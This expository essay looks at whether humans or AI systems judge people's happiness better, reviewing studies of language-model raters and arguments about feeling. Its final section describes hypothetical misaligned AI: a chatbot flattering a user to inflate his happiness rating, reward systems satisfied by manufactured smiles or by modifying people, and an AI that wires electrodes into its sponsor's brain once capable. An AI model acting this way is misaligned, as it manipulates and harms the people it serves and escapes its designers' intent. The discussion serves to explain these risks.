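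These were all fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger ones may do better. Lin found that larger models ranked people more accurately but still varied widely in how many they flagged. Human experts also disagree. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed about the same filmed interviews. No clinicians rated the 189 interviews, so we don't know whether they would have disagreed less than the models.

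If a rater's scores are always too high, the error may do little harm when JEREMY compares the party with the dinner, but it matters if a town uses the scores to decide who is unhappy enough to get help.

### Judging from a list of facts

A government might want to estimate people's happiness from facts such as age, income and health, without asking them how happy they are. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on this task with survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. For each person, a model received a profile that included income, health, religion and trust in government, and estimated how satisfied that person was with life.

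The language models' guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regression, a standard statistical method that weights each fact and adds up the results, was off by 1.37. Regression had an important advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to other people's answers in the same survey, while the language models relied on their general training. So the result doesn't show that regression is better than a language model with the same preparation. The language models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini.

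Still, 1.80 is a large error. Life satisfaction in this kind of survey has a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, someone who ignored the profiles and guessed the average score for everyone would be off by about 1.7 or 1.8 points. The worst model seems to have done hardly any better than that. Even regression improved on that guess by only about 0.4 points, which suggests that a list of facts about Ann contains fairly little information about how satisfied she is.

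The models got the direction of most effects right. For example, they predicted that ill and unemployed people would be less satisfied, but they exaggerated the difference. They also gave too much weight to education, and too little to income and to how free people feel to run their own lives. Differences between countries almost disappeared in their predictions. After allowing for personal circumstances, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are more satisfied than Americans, but the models predicted that they would be equally or less satisfied. The models' errors tended to be larger in poorer countries, which produce less of the text that models are trained on.

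All the predictions, including those from the regression, were least accurate for people who rated their lives 4 or lower. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to find people who need help.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and 93,901 people. Among people in the same income group, real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The average for the models' guesses ranged from 0.86 to 1.64 points, so the models understated the spread by 24 to 60 per cent, with Gemini 3.8 Flash coming closest.

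The models reproduced much of the link between income and satisfaction. Each step up a ten-step income scale goes with about 0.22 more points of satisfaction in people's real answers, and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the models' guesses. As in the real answers, satisfaction in the models' guesses varied more among poor people than among better-off people.

A narrow spread can result from making the best possible guesses. When Ben's sister put him 2 standard deviations above average, the best guess about his own answer was only 0.84 above. If we made the best possible guess about everyone from ratings like hers, the spread of our guesses would be 58 per cent smaller than the spread of the real answers. Regression also produced a narrower spread than the real answers in the 2026 study, for the same reason. Guesses that covered the full range would look more realistic but would usually be further from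 each person's real answer.

The narrow spread becomes a problem when someone uses the guesses in place of a survey. A town that used a model to estimate how many of its residents were miserable would probably get too low a number. Even a realistic spread wouldn't show that the model was right about individuals. If we shuffled the guesses among people with the same income, the spread and the income pattern would stay the same, but people would have someone else's score.

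### People and machines with the same material

To test the more interesting reading of the Andersons' argument, we would have to give a human and a machine the same evidence about someone's happiness and compare how accurately they judge it. Such direct comparisons are rare.

Hobbs and Ong (2023), in *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, come fairly close to comparing human and AI judgements of happiness. They used 1,044 written answers from American surveys to the question "What do you do to make life go well?" A language model estimated how likely each answer was to be about "thriving", "struggling" or "suffering", and the researchers subtracted the "struggling" and "suffering" estimates from the "thriving" estimate. Research assistants labelled the same answers using written instructions based on the same three words.

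The assistants agreed with each other (0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) more than they agreed with the model (0.39). This seems to be partly because the assistants knew what question people were answering. The model tended to treat mentions of religion as a sign of trouble, perhaps because people often write about prayer in a crisis, but someone who says she prays every morning to make life go well is probably not in one.

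But the model's agreement with the assistants doesn't show that its scores were accurate. The assistants gave lower scores to longer answers, although people who wrote more were, if anything, slightly happier by their own account. Hobbs and Ong also compared both sets of scores with facts such as people's health, wealth and risk of dying in the following years. After they corrected the assistants' scores for length, the two sets gave broadly similar results, though the model's scores were often linked to these facts a little more strongly. The assistants had been told to label what each answer was about, not to judge how well its writer was doing, so the comparison wasn't quite a test of how well people and AI judge happiness.

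Language models already compare well with friends and relatives at judging personality. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* tested seven commercial models on video diaries and people's spontaneous thoughts. Their scores agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings do in published research, or better. The average of all seven models' scores agreed best, much as ratings from several informants do better than ratings from one. But the friends and relatives in that research hadn't watched the diaries, so they and the models weren't judging from the same material.

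### Why the results cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put all these figures in order and see whether people or machines come out on top.

| Judge | Evidence | What it estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and relatives | knowing the person | happiness, satisfaction and moods | correlation 0.42 |
| Trained transformer (Kjell and colleagues) | descriptions of one's own life | life satisfaction | correlation 0.80 |
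| GPT-4.1 (Hong and colleagues) | reasons for a rating | rating of a day at a game | correlation 0.82, mean error 1.29 |
| Best of 12 language models (Loweimi and colleagues) | a minute or two of speech | psychological well-being | correlation 0.44 |
| Regression (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | survey profile | life satisfaction | mean error 1.37 |
| Four language models (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | survey profile | life satisfaction | mean error 1.57 to 1.80 |

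The transformer read people's own statements about how satisfied they were, made minutes before they filled in a questionnaire on the same subject. Ben's sister had to rely on what she remembered of him. If she had read the same statement, she might have done as well as the transformer, or better, so the table doesn't show that a transformer knows people twice as well as their friends do.

The measures of accuracy also differ. A judge who rates everyone exactly three points too low has a perfect correlation with self-reports and a mean error of 3. In a group where everyone answers 7 or 8, a judge who always says 7.5 has a mean error of 0.5 but doesn't distinguish the happier people from the less happy ones. We can't convert one measure into the other without knowing how widely the answers vary and whether the judge tends to be too high or too low.

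Percentages can mislead even more. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), language models sorted people into two groups by life satisfaction and were right about 93.5 per cent of the time, which looks far better than anything in the table. On a stricter measure, which gives both groups equal importance however small one is, the best model scored about 73 per cent. A gap like this is common when one group is much larger than the other. If 93 people in 100 were satisfied, a program that labelled everyone satisfied would be right 93 per cent of the time but score only about 48 per cent on the stricter measure.

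Training also affects accuracy. A system trained on thousands of answers to the same survey learns that people in one country rarely say 10 and people in another often do. A friend who has never seen the survey may judge someone's happiness well but still guess the wrong score.

### Self-report as the yardstick

Almost all these studies treat the person's own answer as the truth. This is convenient, and there is often nothing better to use. But because a judge gets the highest possible score by agreeing with that answer, such studies cannot show that a judge knows someone's happiness better than the person reports it.

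Suppose Ann has been miserable for months but doesn't want to worry anyone, so she tells a survey that her happiness is 8. Her sister, who has seen her crying, guesses 5. An AI system trained on thousands of surveys predicts 8 because people with Ann's job and income tend to give that answer. Accuracy is usually measured against the person's own answer, so the AI's estimate counts as exactly right and the sister's as three points off, even though the sister noticed Ann's unhappiness and the AI did not.

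The same thing can happen across a whole study. Suppose real differences in happiness account for 60 per cent of the variance in people's answers, and the rest comes from haste, politeness and habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The ratings of a judge who knew everyone's happiness perfectly would correlate with those answers at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77. A judge who was worse at seeing happiness but good at predicting these habits could score higher. Hobbs and Ong avoided training their model on people's self-ratings partly because it could learn to copy the biases in them.

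The figure of 0.42 for friends and relatives is therefore hard to interpret, because it is consistent with different levels of informant accuracy. If self-reports are perfect, 0.42 is the correlation between informant ratings and real happiness. But if self-reports and informant ratings are equally accurate, and their errors are unrelated, then each has a correlation with real happiness of √0.42 ≈ 0.65.

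Comparing more than two judges could help show how accurate each one is. Suppose a study of many people like Ann finds that their self-reports have a correlation of 0.42 with their sisters' ratings and 0.42 with their colleagues' ratings, but the sisters' and colleagues' ratings have a correlation of only 0.30 with each other. If everyone's errors are unrelated, self-reports would be the most accurate of the three, with a correlation of about 0.77 with real happiness, compared with about 0.55 for each of the other two. But the errors are probably related. If Ann is unhappy but tells everyone she is fine, her sister and her colleague may both believe her, and all three will then give the same wrong answer.

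Researchers can also check judges against something other than a rating. Hobbs and Ong found that people's multiple-choice answers about well-being were much more strongly related to their ratings of their own personality than their written answers were. Both kinds of answer were about equally related to more objective facts about health, wealth and family. They concluded that part of the strong link between personality and happiness comes from asking about both in the same way. For example, someone who likes to pick high numbers will pick them for both "cheerful" and "satisfied".

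This is good evidence that self-ratings reflect people's habits of answering as well as their happiness. But health and wealth are not the same as happiness. A judge could do well on this test just by noticing illness, because a text that mentions three hospital visits may predict an early death very well even if its writer is content.

How much the problem matters depends on what happiness is. If happiness is satisfaction with one's life, a sincere and careful answer is very close to the happiness itself. A machine could correct a slip or a polite lie, but not much more, and it isn't clear what it would mean for it to know better than the person. If happiness is a feeling or an emotional condition, the answer is only evidence about it. A sister or a machine could then in principle be right when Ann is wrong, but we couldn't show this by comparing their judgments with Ann's answer.

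Forecasts are different because they can be checked against a later answer. The German widows predicted how satisfied they would be in five years, then reported how satisfied they were when that time came. A machine would have forecast better than the widows if its predictions had been closer to their later reports. The host could run a small version of this test by giving Ann, her sister and a language model the same information about the guests and the music, asking each to predict how Ann will rate the party, and then asking Ann during the party. After enough parties, the results would show which of the three forecasts Ann's answers best, but not whether her answers are right.

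## Whether judging happiness requires feeling it

Ann's sister has enjoyed some parties, but a language model that predicts how Ann will rate a party may never have enjoyed anything. Some people would say this disqualifies the model, however closely its predictions match Ann's answers, because it uses the word "pleasure" without knowing what pleasure is.

### How people and language models reach a judgement

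Someone who wants to know how Ben feels can imagine being in his place, apply what she knows about people in general, read his face and voice, or ask him. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes imagining as two judgements. She first predicts how she would react, then adjusts that prediction for the ways she thinks Ben differs from her.

Some researchers think we understand other people's feelings by partly reproducing them. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Ruetgen et al., 2015) describes an account in which we understand someone's pain by using the same mental representations as when we are in pain ourselves. Brain scans give this some support, since several areas respond both to our own pain and to the sight of another person's. But Ruetgen et al. warn that scans alone can't establish it, because some of those areas also respond to things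 unlike pain, such as any event that stands out.

People write a lot about what pleases and hurts them, so a language model trained to predict text will learn that funerals go with grief and promotions with celebration. When a model estimates someone's satisfaction from a survey profile, as in the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, it does something close to what a person does when applying general knowledge. A chatbot can also ask Ann questions, which JEREMY couldn't do, but it has no memories of parties to draw on.

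### The argument from feeling

The argument against the machine has two premises:

1. Weighing a pleasure requires knowing what it is like.
2. A machine doesn't know what any pleasure is like.
3. So a machine can't weigh pleasures.

The first premise is appealing. Mill relied on something like it when he left the ranking of two pleasures to people who had experienced both. A machine that has learned about pleasure only from text seems to be like a person blind from birth who has read about sunsets but doesn't know what it is like to see one.

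The blind man could still say quite a lot about how much sunsets are worth to people. If his wife would give up two hours of music for one sunset, he can learn this from her and plan their holiday accordingly. In the same way, a machine that isn't a competent judge could rely on Ann, who is, by learning from her how many hours of the dinner she would trade for an hour of the party.

A defender of the premise can answer that somebody still has to feel the pleasures, or there would be no verdicts for the machine to copy. It would have no basis for judging a new pleasure that nobody has compared with anything. This is a good answer, but it reduces the premise to a much narrower, testable claim that a judge without the relevant feelings will do badly where there are no reports from other people.

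Personal experience is also of limited help in comparing one person's feelings with another's. The host knows what loud music is like for her, but she can't directly observe whether Ben dislikes it more than Ann enjoys it. Robbins thought nobody could answer that kind of question scientifically.

The second premise is disputed. Some philosophers and scientists think feeling requires a living body or a particular kind of brain, while others think the right organisation of information would be enough, whatever it runs on. They have no agreed test for whether something feels. Asking a language model whether it feels anything doesn't help much, since it learned how to describe feelings from the writing of people who have them.

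If some AI systems do have feelings, the second premise is false as stated, but those systems might not be much better at judging Ann's happiness. A machine that knows what its own states are like may still not know what a warm bath is like for her, and its pleasures could be very different from ours. It might also assume that she feels as it does. A hedonistic utilitarian would also have to add the machine's own pleasure to the total, so the machine would have a stake in the case it was judging.

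### Taking suffering into account without emotions

The Andersons discussed a similar argument in 2007. Their critic holds that only a being with feelings can appreciate the feelings of others, and that nobody can assess actions morally without appreciating those feelings. The Andersons agreed that acting morally requires sensitivity to suffering, that in humans this means empathy, and that empathy requires having had similar emotions oneself. But they didn't think the same was clearly true of machines, because a designer might train a machine to take suffering into account in its calculations without giving it any emotions.

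The Andersons added that emotions such as anger or fear can carry people away, so that they fail to follow principles they accept. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard had argued that computers need emotions to make rational decisions. She cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on people who lack emotion and who repeat bad decisions or can't decide in time. The Andersons replied that evolution may have made human decisions depend on emotion, but that a machine designed to learn from its errors and work within a time limit needn't have these problems. A chess program, for example, chooses its move before its clock runs out without being anxious about losing.

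JEREMY already takes suffering into account crudely, since a −2 counts against an action although nothing in the program suffers. But that number is an estimate by a user who has been miserable at a party before. The Andersons' reply does not settle whether a machine without feelings could make the estimate.

### People who have never felt pain

The few people born unable to feel physical pain provide a test of the first premise. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) studied how such patients judge other people's pain. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), none of the twelve patients showed any discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, hard pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50°C on the face and limbs. The cause was in the nerves that carry pain signals from the body, not in the brain.

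The patients and a large comparison group did three tasks.

| Task | What the judge had to go on | How the patients compared |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | a short description in words | no difference |
| Faces | the expression | very similar |
| Video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar | the event alone, with no visible or audible sign of pain | lower and more varied ratings |

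The patients had never felt a bite or a drill, but they had heard other people talk about both and had seen people wince. They did worse only on the clips, where they had to work out from the fall itself how much it hurt. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings for both faces and accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people without normal experience of pain can still recognise it in others, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

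This counts against the first premise in its strongest form, and against the Andersons' concession that human empathy requires having had similar feelings oneself. But with only twelve patients, the study would probably miss a real difference of half a standard deviation on the first two tasks. It also compared the patients' ratings with those of other observers, not with those of the people who fell. If observers tend to exaggerate how much a fall hurts, the patients' lower ratings could have been closer to the truth.

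A more important limit is that the patients could feel many other things. They had presumably been frightened, lonely and disappointed, and could draw on this when they saw someone in distress. A 2009 follow-up by Danziger and two colleagues gives some support to this idea. The British Psychological Society reports that, while watching painful clips, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The researchers suggested that the patients used emotional perspective taking to compensate for being unable to simulate the pain.

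Most of us empathise to some extent with pains we have never felt. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who wasn't involved in the study, asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. These people have felt other pains. A machine with no feelings at all would lack even this starting point, so the study's patients don't show that a machine could do as well as they did.

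Some experiments use placebo painkillers to temporarily dull people's own pain, then test whether they empathize less with the pain of others. Ruetgen et al. concluded from one such experiment that empathy for pain is grounded in our own pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* found less support for a more specific version of this idea, that people judge an injured hand by simulating the injury in their own. The researchers put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people, who then felt less pain there than in their left hands. If they had judged injuries by simulating them, they should have rated injuries to right hands as less painful. They didn't, and their brain scans showed no such difference either. The gel might still have dulled empathy for both hands equally, which this comparison couldn't detect.

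The patients' mistakes are the most useful result for predicting where a language model might go wrong. Like the patients, a model can learn from people's descriptions and reactions that having a tooth drilled hurts, because people complain about it so often. We expect it to have more trouble with an unusual event that nobody has described, where a person might flinch before thinking.

### When one's own feelings mislead

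Feelings can also make a judge less accurate. When people imagine being lost without food or water, those who have just exercised expect thirst to bother them more than those about to exercise do. People make the same kind of mistake about others. *We don't project our visceral states* (Bownds, 2012) includes the abstract of a study in which people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much others suffered from thirst. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) found that people projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they hadn't been able to quench it.

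The two-step account explains why knowing Ben well may not prevent this. Suppose the host normally finds loud music somewhat unpleasant (−1 on JEREMY's scale) and correctly believes that Ben minds it one point less, so he would feel neutral. Today she has a headache and imagines the music at −2. She makes the same one-point adjustment and arrives at −1 for Ben. With a likelihood of 0.5, her headache lowers his entry from 0 to −0.5 and the party's score from 1.6 to 1.1, so JEREMY recommends the dinner, which scores 1.3.

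In the study that Bownds quotes, people did not project their own cold or thirst onto others who they believed held opposing political views. This removed one error, but it hardly shows that they understood their opponents better, because they may just have stopped imagining themselves in their opponents' place. If we use our own feelings as a guide only to people we think are like us, we seldom use them to judge the people we probably understand worst.

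Trying harder to imagine the other person's view doesn't seem to help either. Psychologists who tested this found no consistent gain in accuracy, although most people expected one. Imagining another's perspective made people less self-centred and sometimes more confident, but their guesses were no more accurate. Talking to the other person did make them more accurate.

A machine that feels nothing can't project its own thirst or headache onto others, which supports the Andersons' point about emotions. But a language model can make a similar mistake by applying one familiar pattern to everybody. In the survey data used by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, satisfaction rises more with extra income in less developed countries than in richer ones. All four models they tested predicted nearly the same rise in both. The models' training text comes mostly from richer countries, so they seem to treat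 everyone a little as if they lived there.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that language models rely on similarities between words when they judge people's satisfaction. To test this, they invented factors that no real text could connect with happiness, such as "listening to unicorn voices" and "having a dinosaur companion". They grouped the factors in pairs and gave the models fake research papers linking one factor in each pair to higher satisfaction and the other to lower satisfaction. They then added a factor to the profiles of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict the respondents' satisfaction. They also used five phrases for each pair that shifted gradually in meaning from one factor to the other and did not appear in the fake papers.

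With GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA, the predictions changed smoothly across all seven phrases. The closer a phrase was to the "good" factor, the higher the predicted satisfaction. If the models had learned only what the papers said, the predictions should have changed only for the two original factors. When the researchers swapped which factor the papers called good, the slope reversed. Papers about irrelevant factors produced no slope. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions changed in the same direction, but so slightly that the researchers couldn't distinguish them from those of models that had seen no papers about the factors.

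The researchers take this as evidence that the models follow linguistic associations and lack conceptual understanding. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so. A sensible person who was told that listening to unicorn voices makes people happier would probably guess that hearing unicorns sing does too. When we know nothing else about a subject, it is reasonable to expect similar things to have similar effects. Also, no humans took the test for comparison. Claude might have been reluctant to generalise because it was cautious, or because it made little use of what it had read.

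The experiment does reveal a risk that a judge who relies on wording will tend to see people as more alike than they are. "She lives alone" is worded much like "she is lonely", and "he left his job" much like "he lost his job", but these can describe very different lives. Someone who has enjoyed living alone is less likely to confuse the first two. A model could also learn the difference from what people write about living alone, though the experiment didn't test whether any model had.

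The same researchers also tried correcting Claude with a true statement. Claude had greatly overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, predicting that people there would be at least as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances. After it read one sentence about lower average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for all four countries became lower and more accurate, though part of the error remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence didn't mention that region. So a model can use a new fact about how people feel, but the fact may also change its judgements of people the fact doesn't describe.

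### Changing only the income

A newer experiment in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* tested how Claude Sonnet 5's predictions change when only income changes. It used the profiles of 2,000 survey respondents, 200 from each step of a ten-step income scale, and set each profile to all ten incomes in turn. Claude's average prediction rose by 0.154 points per step, or about 1.4 points from the bottom of the scale to the top.

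The experiment also measured how widely the predictions varied. In real answers, and in Claude's predictions from unaltered profiles, satisfaction generally varies more among poorer people than among richer people. Changing only the stated income didn't reproduce this pattern. The spread showed no overall trend from poor to rich, though it was about 21 per cent wider at both ends of the income scale than at its narrowest point.

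Removing income from the profiles hardly changed the decline, which went from 5.5 to 5.4 per cent of Claude's own average spread per income step. The pattern also held for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though it was somewhat weaker. The other facts in the profiles, such as occupation, education and whether the person had recently gone without food or medicine, were evidently enough to produce it.

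This suggests that the model gets the pattern by combining many facts about each person, as a thoughtful human judge would, rather than by reading "low income" and looking up how much poor people's answers vary. But ordinary regression also reproduced much of the pattern on the same survey. Although regression again had the advantage of learning from real satisfaction scores, it is only a weighted sum, so its result shows that a judge can reproduce much of the pattern without understanding what it is like to be poor.

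The two experiments suggest that a machine doesn't need feelings to learn a good deal about what tends to make people satisfied, and that its mistakes come largely from what it has read. Neither experiment can establish whether a model feels anything. Feeling seems to be one useful but fallible source of evidence about other people's happiness, and a judge without it will depend more on what people say.

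### When the machine and the person disagree

Suppose Ben sincerely says he is happy, but a program with access to his messages, sleep records and voice estimates that he is unhappy. Which should we believe?

Ben has strong claims to authority on his own happiness. He has his feelings, while the program has only signs of them, and it learned what those signs mean largely from people like Ben describing how they felt. He also knows things that aren't in any record. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that neither language models nor regression can detect a sudden bereavement or divorce that the survey didn't ask about. Such methods would also miss good news the survey left out, so they couldn't tell if Ben was sleeping badly because he had fallen in love.

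If people are usually right about their own happiness, even a fairly accurate program would be wrong most of the time when it contradicts them. Suppose 1,000 people say they are happy and 100 of them are wrong. A program that correctly identifies 80 per cent of the unhappy people and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the happy ones will flag 80 unhappy people and 180 happy ones. It will therefore be wrong about 180 of the 260 people it contradicts, or 69 per cent. If it wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the happy people, it would be right about 80 of the 125 it contradicts, or 64 per cent. So a program could be accurate enough to take seriously when it contradicts people. But to find out how often it is right, we would need a way to identify the 100 mistaken people without relying on what they say.

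People misjudge their current feelings too, not just how they felt during a colonoscopy or how they will feel in five years. An angry person may shout that he isn't angry. Someone who has been tense for months may stop noticing it, and realise only on the third day of a holiday how bad she had been feeling. Ben might also be answering a slightly different question from the one he was asked. He may conclude that he must be happy because he has a good job and a kind partner, without paying much attention to how he feels.

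How far the program could correct Ben about his happiness depends on what happiness is. It would have little to correct in his considered judgement of his life, but he can easily overlook a gradual change in his moods that shows up in six months of messages. The program might sometimes correct him about how he feels at this moment, since he might well mistake boredom for calm, though he could hardly be in agony without noticing.

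Pataranutaporn and colleagues side with the person, arguing on grounds of both ethics and knowledge that only people's own reports can reveal how they experience their lives. Yet they also allow that when a person misreports something, a model's estimate might occasionally be more accurate. It's hard to accept both claims as they stand, because if an estimate can be closer to the truth than a report, then reports aren't the only way to find out. Their principle is more convincing as a rule about who should have the last word. Without such a rule, a government could use a computer's estimate of its citizens' happiness to overrule their complaints.

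Judging Ben's mood correctly also wouldn't entitle the program to act on it. The patient who refuses an antibiotic may be wrong about what would make him happiest, but the decision is still his. The program could, for example, tell Ben that he has slept four hours a night since March and has stopped answering his friends, and ask him what he makes of it. He may explain it at once, or think about it for a while and change his answer.

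## What happens when a system maximises measured happiness

Suppose the program that detected Ben's sleepless nights, which until now has only estimated his happiness, is changed to raise that estimate as far as it can. The estimate may have been quite accurate while the program only observed him. Once the program acts on him, the estimate can rise because Ben is happier or because it has stopped tracking his happiness, and either counts as success for a program that maximises the estimate.

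### When a high score is partly luck

In the simplest case, the system can only choose among options and can't affect the errors in their scores. For each option,

measured score = true happiness + error

Let true happiness and error vary independently, both following bell curves, with the errors averaging zero. If an option scores d points above average, its expected true advantage is

d × (variance of true happiness) / (variance of true happiness + variance of error)

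When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a choir that scores 4 points above Ben's average activity is probably only about 2 points better. The other 2 points are probably luck.

This is disappointing but not dangerous. If all the scores are equally reliable, halving every advantage leaves the order unchanged, and looking at more options still helps. If true happiness has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the highest score out of ten options brings an average true gain of about 1.1. Choosing from 10,000 brings about 2.7, although the measured gain is twice that.

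The option with the highest score may not have the highest expected happiness if its score is less reliable. Suppose true happiness has a variance of 1. A walking group scores 3 points above average with an error variance of 1, so its expected advantage is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. A new app scores 4 points above average with an error variance of 4, so its expected advantage is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. A system given each score's error variance can correct for this and choose the walking group.

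Rare but large errors are harder to correct. Suppose one option in 1,000 adds 10 false points, for instance by leaving a television comedy on near a microphone used to count laughter. A set of ten options has only a 1 per cent chance of including a faulty one. A set of 10,000 will include about ten, and one of those will almost certainly have the highest score. The system is then in effect choosing among those ten, so the true gain falls from 2.7 to about 1, the same as if it had searched only ten options in the first place.

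### When the system can change the score

A system that acts on people can also create errors in the measurement. For example, a chatbot might have ten hours to spend with Ben and the goal of maximising the rating he gives his happiness afterwards. Each hour of help with his sleep raises both his happiness and his rating by 1 point. Each hour of flattery raises his rating by 3 points and does nothing for his happiness. Ten hours of help would add 10 points to both, but ten hours of flattery would add 30 to the rating, so the chatbot flatters him. If each hour of flattery also lowers his happiness by half a point, perhaps because he puts off seeing a doctor, ten hours of it still produces the highest rating but leaves him 5 points less happy than when he started.

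High accuracy in earlier tests wouldn't prevent this. A correlation of 0.8 between a program's estimates and people's answers describes people whom nobody was trying to influence. Their ratings and their happiness rise together because the same things, such as sleep and good company, affect both, whereas flattery affects only the rating. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because flattery raises them all. People often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

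### Hibbard's proposal and the manufactured smiles

The best-known dispute about maximising measured happiness began with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that laws for robots, like Isaac Asimov's, would fail because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. He proposed giving machines values instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines learned as the reward that shapes the behaviour of more intelligent machines, which could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth.

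Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number such as the average. If ten people are at 8 and two are at 2, the average is 7, and it rises to 8 if the two unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it most. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he suggested that the machine could keep counting dead people at the lowest possible happiness. If the lowest score is 0, the two deaths would lower the average to 80/12, or about 6.7.

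Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, thought the proposal would fail in a different way. He argued in an email exchange from Hibbard (2003) that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy the measure, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. Later versions of his objection used molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy instead of mannequins.

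Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, argues that examples of smiles can't rule this out. A machine that learns from labelled pictures has to extend the labels to pictures it hasn't seen, and many rules fit the same labels. For example, there are 16 possible pictures made of four black or white pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". If people label ten of them, six remain, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit every label. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions, so people could label only a minute share of them. Which rule the machine adopts depends on how it learns. If its training pictures show smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, the labels don't determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile.

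In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that the objection contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

Yudkowsky responds that telling two things apart doesn't settle which of them counts. We all know the Mona Lisa is paint, but many of us would still say she is smiling. Similarly, a machine could distinguish a doll from a child perfectly and still receive the same reward for both.

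Hibbard is right that a good recognition system is unlikely to confuse a crude drawing with a person. Today's language models can easily explain why a doll isn't happy. But that knowledge protects people only if it affects what the machine pursues. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making the same point about an AI whose final goal is to make us happy. The AI might understand that what it is doing isn't what we meant, and still have no reason to do what we meant. The commentary also mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who replies that this worry assumes a kind of AI that nobody has to build. That seems fair, but Hibbard's original design, in which a fixed recogniser supplies the reward, is fairly close to that kind of AI.

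Hibbard had already revised the design by then. In an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) quoted his 2004 proposal that the machine should keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and be rewarded for this learning when the people it currently recognises agree. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could then manufacture things that say "Yes, that's happiness!" He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not help, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into a smile.

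By 2012 Hibbard had replaced smiles with long-term life satisfaction as the thing to maximise. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, written that year, acknowledges a different error, which is that a machine maximising life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot. Modifying people is the more serious problem, because it would arise even if the machine measured real people's satisfaction perfectly.

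Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that machines should learn human values statistically, and that "model-based" utility functions can prevent a machine from deluding itself. These functions score the state of the world as the machine models it, rather than the raw signal from a sensor. A robot with this design would gain nothing by holding a photograph of a smiling Ben in front of its camera. It could still gain by changing Ben, unless its learned values counted against that.

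### Missing happiness, or losing something else

Yudkowsky's drug and his mannequins illustrate two failures. The mannequins feel nothing, so the score rises without anyone being happy. People on the drug might really feel wonderful, but they might also stop caring about their children. A better detector of happiness would rule out the mannequins but would still give the drug a high score.

The idea of producing pleasure directly comes partly from experiments on rats. The Next Web (2021) recounts that the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats' brains in 1953. When rats could switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever, some did so again and again. This doesn't prove that they enjoyed it, since an animal can feel driven to do something without liking it, so stimulating the brain directly might not produce happiness. "Wireheading" now refers both to this kind of stimulation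 and to an AI system's tampering with its own reward signal.

Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer has to define it in a form a computer can use. He also describes an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being charming and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better and more reliably. The AI did well in all its earlier tests because it didn't yet have this option.

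In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) apply the same reasoning to several moral theories. They imagine a genie that can reshape the universe and literally follows whatever theory we give it. The table compares some of their cases with the smiles example.

| What the system pursues | A plan that scores well | Is anyone happier? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
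| Smiles | paralyse everyone's face in a smile | no | control of their faces, and probably much of their happiness |
| Pleasure | alter people's brains so that lying still feels as good as possible | yes, if happiness is pleasure | friendship, work and most of what they cared about |
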